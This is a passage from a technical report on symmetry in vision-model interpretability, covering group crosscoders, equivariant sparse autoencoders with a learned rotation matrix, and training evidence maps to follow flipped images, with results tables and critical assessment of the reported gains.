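| 0° | (0.8, 0) | "Arrow up" = 0.8 | "Arrow" = 0.8, no turn |
| 90° | (0, 0.8) | "Arrow left" = 0.8 | "Arrow" = 0.8, then M |
| 180° | (−0.8, 0) | "Arrow down" = 0.8 | "Arrow" = 0.8, then M² |
| 270° | (0, −0.8) | "Arrow right" = 0.8 | "Arrow" = 0.8, then M³ |

Scores cannot be negative, so a latent with the direction (1, 0) can rebuild (0.8, 0) but not (−0.8, 0). Rebuilding each picture with a single active latent therefore takes four latents without M, but only one with it. For the half turn, the decoder first produces 0.8 · (1, 0) = (0.8, 0), and applying M twice gives (−0.8, 0).

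Sparse autoencoders trained on real networks also learn separate latents for separate orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found some latents that closely match the network's known curve detectors and others that respond to curves at orientations that no single unit was known to detect.

### Group crosscoders

Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) introduces a way to find out which of these latents are rotated copies of each other. A group crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations for the original image and predicts the activations for every transformed copy. Each latent i therefore has a separate direction D_i(g) for each transformation g:

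predicted activations for gx = f1(x)D1(g) + … + fm(x)Dm(g) + b(g).

The scores f depend only on the original image. Training minimises the squared error over all the copies, plus a penalty that keeps most scores at zero.

Comparing a latent's directions across rotations shows its symmetry. Gorton trained a crosscoder on an early layer of InceptionV1, using 16 rotations of each image and their mirror images. The directions of a curve latent matched only after a full turn, while those of a line latent also matched after a half turn.

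Two latents for the same curve at different orientations should have the same list of directions in a different order. Gorton therefore scored each pair of latents by their highest cosine similarity across all the reorderings the group allows. A map based on this score separated the latents into recognisable families, such as corners and divots. The latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder formed less distinct families, but their map used plain cosine similarity, which does not match up rotated copies, so the choice of measure may explain some of the difference.

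A crosscoder finds the relationship between rotated latents without merging them, and its size grows with the number of transformations in the group. For a layer with 256 activations, an ordinary decoder with 2,048 latents has about 0.5 million weights. A crosscoder with the same number of latents needs 2.1 million for the four quarter turns and 16.8 million for Gorton's 32 transformations.

### One latent and a shared matrix

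Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the separate directions with one matrix that all latents share. Sparse autoencoders rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a layer's activations ψ(x) are a sum of concept directions D_i, each multiplied by a score z_i. Erdogan and Lucic extend it to transformed images:

ψ(gx) = z1ρ(g)D1 + … + zkρ(g)Dk.

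The scores are the same for every version of the image, and the matrix ρ(g) transforms the directions. For p quarter turns, ρ(g) is M^p. With 256 activations, M is a 256 × 256 matrix, so it adds 65,536 parameters to the autoencoder, however many transformations the group contains.

The matrix also helps show which concepts are invariant. If "red" has a direction that M leaves unchanged, turning the image does not affect how the layer represents red. The direction for "arrow" does change, even though the arrow's score stays the same.

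The encoder has to give all four versions of an image the same scores, and Erdogan and Lucic observed that a linear encoder may fail to learn this. The arrow example shows the difficulty. A score of the form ReLU(w·a + b) can be equal and positive for (0.8, 0), (−0.8, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.8) only if w is zero, and then it no longer depends on the arrow at all. The sum |a1| + |a2| would work, and an encoder with one hidden layer can compute it as

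ReLU(a1) + ReLU(−a1) + ReLU(a2) + ReLU(−a2).

Erdogan and Lucic therefore add a hidden layer. In this example, the four direction detectors still exist, but as hidden units of the encoder instead of latents that an analyst would inspect.

During training, one version of each image is its "canonical" view x. Erdogan and Lucic tried three losses that make the autoencoder invariant to image rotation.

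| Loss | What it compares | What it can update |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical reconstruction | Activations rebuilt from a turned copy, and the true activations of the canonical view | Encoder and decoder |
| Latent invariance | Scores of a turned copy, and scores of the canonical view | Encoder |
| Output invariance | Activations rebuilt from a turned copy, and those rebuilt from the canonical view | Encoder and decoder |

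The first loss is ‖ψ(x) − D(E(ψ(g^p x)))‖², where E and D are now the autoencoder's encoder and decoder. Its targets differ between images, which prevents collapse. The other two losses need a reconstruction term to prevent collapse.

Erdogan and Lucic train M separately from the autoencoder by minimising ‖ψ(g^p x) − M^p ψ(x)‖². M starts as the identity matrix, which is already correct if the layer is invariant. For the group that also contains flips, they learn a second matrix R. The autoencoder and the matrices have different losses, so training one does not change the other.

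### How well one matrix describes a turn

The method depends on a linear rule for how the activations change, but such a rule may not exist. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, show that a network can be equivariant as a whole without every layer being equivariant, although they conjecture that convolutional networks trained to be equivariant will have equivariant layers. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove that, under certain conditions on the parameters of an equivariant network, parameters can be chosen that make every layer equivariant without changing the overall function. Both results concern networks that are equivariant as a whole, but most image models are only approximately equivariant, if at all, so one has to measure how well a matrix fits.

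Erdogan and Lucic measured this on three image datasets. The first was artificial, with one of eight shapes in each quarter of the picture. They trained two small autoencoders on it, one convolutional and one fully connected, and also used a pretrained vision transformer. The second had 10,000 galaxy pictures, and the model was a convolutional network pretrained on a million galaxies. The third had 41,906 pictures of single blood cells, and the model was a vision transformer trained on more than 380,000 such cells.

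The table gives R², the share of the variance in the transformed activations that a prediction explains. "No change" means predicting that the activations stay the same. The last column, calculated for this report from the published values, gives the share of the "no change" error that M removes for quarter turns.

| Model | Quarter turns, no change | Quarter turns, with M | Turns and flips, no change | Turns and flips, learned matrices | Error removed by M |
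|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, convolutional | 0.176 | 0.993 | 0.200 | 0.973 | 99% |
| Shapes, fully connected | 0.668 | 0.998 | 0.686 | 0.972 | 99% |
| Shapes, vision transformer | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.950 | 0.984 | 62% |
| Galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 | 0.921 | 0.951 | 37% |
| Blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 | 0.806 | 0.888 | 48% |

On the shapes, the learned matrices explained more than 97% of the variance for every model. For the two small autoencoders, this is strong evidence that a turn acts almost linearly on the activations. For the pretrained models, R² is high because the activations change little when the image turns, so even predicting no change works well. On the galaxies, M removed only about a third of the remaining error, and the rest of the change does not follow the linear rule.

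### More useful features, less accurate reconstruction

Erdogan and Lucic first tested their autoencoder on a toy model with known features, so they could check whether training recovered them. With orbits of 8, 16 and 32 versions, it found the features more accurately than the other autoencoders did, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. It also had far fewer parameters than a group crosscoder or ordinary autoencoders with extra latents for each orientation.

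They asked 180 yes/no questions about the shapes, such as whether a picture contains a given shape, or whether the shape is in a certain quarter of the picture or at a certain orientation. For each question, they selected the few latents that differed most between "yes" and "no" pictures, rebuilt the activations from those latents alone, and trained a probe on the rebuilt activations.

The table gives F1 scores for quarter turns, averaged over the three models. The autoencoder allows eight active latents per picture, and the probe uses the eight selected latents. The archetypal autoencoder is a variant whose directions must be weighted averages of real activations. The wide autoencoder has extra latents so it can learn each orientation separately. The last column gives the range over the three invariance losses.

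| Question about | Archetypal | Ordinary | Ordinary, wide | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.773 | 0.835–0.840 |
| Shape and position | 0.344 | 0.539 | 0.494 | 0.609–0.615 |
| Shape and orientation | 0.628 | 0.747 | 0.728 | 0.863–0.865 |
| Shape, position and orientation | 0.438 | 0.602 | 0.563 | 0.691–0.699 |

The equivariant autoencoder did better in almost every such comparison in the paper. The exception was a test on shape and position that included flips and used 16 selected latents, where the wide autoencoder scored 0.639 and the best equivariant one scored 0.599.

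The equivariant autoencoder's advantage on questions about orientation is probably overstated. Its scores are meant not to depend on orientation, so its reconstructed activations can contain the orientation only because the experimenters supply the correct p in M^p. The other autoencoders are not given this information. Questions about shape alone make a fairer comparison, and on those the equivariant autoencoder's gain over the ordinary one is about 0.06.

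The galaxy and blood-cell tests avoid this problem because their probes use only the scores, and the labels (four classes of galaxy and 18 types of blood cell) do not depend on orientation. In Erdogan and Lucic's charts, the equivariant autoencoders gave the most accurate probes on both datasets. With enough latents, the galaxy probes matched one trained on the model's full activations. The latent-invariance loss worked best for blood cells and worst for galaxies, so the best choice of loss depends on the dataset.

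Ordinary autoencoders nevertheless rebuilt the activations more accurately than equivariant ones on the galaxies, the blood cells and the vision transformer for shapes. On the galaxies, the invariance loss that produced the worst probes of the three also produced the best reconstructions. Part of the reconstruction error probably comes from M, which would miss about 12% of the variance in a blood cell's turned activations even if the decoder rebuilt the canonical ones perfectly. On the two small shape models, however, the equivariant autoencoders rebuilt the activations better than ordinary and archetypal ones of the same width.

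Reconstruction error weights all changes in the activations equally, including those unrelated to the concept an analyst wants to find. Someone choosing an autoencoder to find cell types should therefore compare probes as well as reconstruction errors. The error matters more if the rebuilt activations will be put back into the model.

### Choosing the group and the orientation

An analyst has to choose the group before training, and a poor choice can merge different concepts. If the group includes half turns, for example, a single latent could stand for both 6 and 9. Erdogan and Lucic learn M from the model's activations instead of fixing it in advance, which reduces the risk that M doesn't match the model. But a learned M could accurately describe the change from a 6 to a 9, so learning it doesn't show whether the transformation preserves the concept. They leave larger and continuous groups,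 such as rotations by any angle, to future work.

The four shapes in each picture also turn together, but a street photograph might contain one arrow pointing up and another pointing left. No single power of M can describe both, so the autoencoder would again need more than one arrow latent.

Rebuilding the activations of a new photograph requires knowing its orientation p. Erdogan and Lucic knew p in their experiments because they had turned the images themselves. Checking only whether a concept is present does not require p, because the scores do not depend on it. To rebuild the activations without knowing p, the user could try every power of M and keep the result closest to the real activations. If the real activations are (−0.8, 0), the four candidates are (0.8, 0), (0, 0.8), (−0.8, 0) and (0, −0.8), so the user would correctly choose a half turn. The choice could be unreliable if M were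 less accurate or the layer hardly changed when the image turned.

The canonical view may also be arbitrary, since some objects, such as galaxies, have no natural upright position. To test how much this matters, Erdogan and Lucic repeated the toy experiment, with orbits of four, choosing the canonical views at random in each of five runs. With 16 latents and the latent-invariance loss, the learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the true features, and the best single latent for each feature detected it with an F1 score of 0.73. They describe the loss of performance as slight and attribute it to the canonical features being less close to perpendicular. However, the F1 score had a standard deviation of 0.12 across runs, so an unlucky choice could do noticeably worse. With too many latents (32), the F1 score fell to 0.45.

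### Does the model merge orientations too?

A single "arrow" latent may describe the pictures well but the model poorly. If the network has separate detectors for each direction and uses them differently, merging them into one latent hides part of how the network works. Accurate probes cannot rule this out, because they show only that the latents contain information about the labels.

The weights of InceptionV1 offer evidence for both descriptions. Olah and colleagues found that a curve detector excites the detector for the same orientation in the next layer and inhibits the one for the opposite orientation, so the network treats the two orientations as different. But the pattern of weights rotates with the orientation, so one rule describes the connections of all the curve detectors. A shared latent with a matrix expresses that rule more compactly than a list of separate latents.

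The best group may also change from layer to layer. Olah and colleagues report that rotated copies become less common in the middle layers of InceptionV1, while mirror-image pairs become more common. An autoencoder based on quarter turns might therefore suit the early layers, while one based on flips might suit the later ones.

A more direct test would change the model's activations. An analyst could raise the "curve" score, rebuild the activations with M^p and check whether the next layer responds as it does to a real curve at that orientation. Erdogan and Lucic did a simpler test on the shapes. They put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measured the error in its output. For the two small autoencoders, the equivariant version had lower error than ordinary and archetypal ones of the same width. This suggests that the equivariant version preserved what those models use, but the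 test does not check individual latents.

### Training evidence maps to move with the image

A map of the evidence for a decision should move with the image, while a "wheel" score should stay the same because it contains no position. If a left-right flip moves a fire engine's wheels from the lower left to the lower right, an unchanged map would highlight empty road. Both requirements follow from the assumption that the model uses the same wheels before and after the flip.

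Earlier training methods of this kind mostly compared maps based on gradients. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, object that such maps can agree even when the model relies on different evidence. Their own maps come from showing the model parts of the image and measuring its response. They want the map A to satisfy

A(t(x)) ≈ t(A(x)),

where t is a transformation that leaves the label correct. Their training method applies this condition as follows:

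1. Divide the image into 16 regions and start from a black picture.
2. Add the region that most improves a score. The score rises when the visible regions support the predicted class, when the model is confident, and when the hidden regions contain little evidence for the class.
3. Repeat until the visible regions alone give the class a score of 0.7. The result is an ordered list of regions.
4. Flip the image and the list from left to right.
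5. At each step on the flipped image, penalise the model if another region scores higher than the corresponding region on the list, or comes within a margin δ of it.
6. Penalise the model if the complete list no longer gives the class a score of at least 0.7 + δ.

If q(r) is the score after adding region r, and r* is the region on the list, the penalty in step 5 is the average of

max(0, q(r) − q(r*) + δ)

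over all steps and all other candidate regions. Training adds the penalties from steps 5 and 6 to the usual classification loss. It skips them for images that the model misclassifies, classifies with low confidence or needs too many regions to recognise, since the list for such an image would be a poor target.

Jiao and colleagues tested the method with two sizes of vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. "Stability" measures how much the evidence regions overlap before and after a left-right flip. "Insertion" is high if adding the most important regions first quickly restores the prediction, and "deletion" is low if removing them first quickly destroys it.

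| Measure | Base model, before | Base model, after | Large model, before | Large model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.60% | 93.32% | 92.18% | 91.91% |
| Stability | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Insertion | 0.450 | 0.684 | 0.431 | 0.549 |
| Deletion | 0.136 | 0.052 | 0.140 | 0.021 |

The gain in stability overstates how much better the maps follow the image, because the maps also became smaller. The base model's evidence regions shrank from about 55% of the image to 31% (24% in another of the paper's tables). The stability measure divides the area that both regions share by the area that either covers. If the two regions together cover more than two-thirds of the image, it multiplies the result by the fraction left uncovered. Two regions of 55% that overlap only by chance would score about 0.08, and two regions of 31% about 0.18. Both models beat chance, but the margin grew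 much less than the scores did.

The gains also depend on the kind of map. On maps from a gradient-based method that the training did not use, the base model's evidence fell on the labelled object about as often as before (86.4% of images versus 86.6%).

For other transformations, Jiao and colleagues report prediction accuracy on the full ImageNet, but not the stability of the maps. The accuracy of ResNet-50 on rotated images rose from 67.65% to 68.34%, and its average accuracy over crops, rotations, distortions and changes of scale rose by 0.55 points. ConvNeXt-B, another convolutional network, gained 0.33 points on average but lost 0.16 points on rotated images. On unaltered images, ResNet-50 lost 0.12 points and ConvNeXt-B lost 0.30. These figures are provisional, because the preprint still contains unfilled placeholders.

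The method roughly doubles training time, from 2.6 to 5.4 hours per pass through ImageNet for the base vision transformer. It is also unclear whether the maps would rotate with an image turned by 90 degrees. Testing this would require measuring the maps' overlap on rotated images, preferably with a kind of map that the training did not use.
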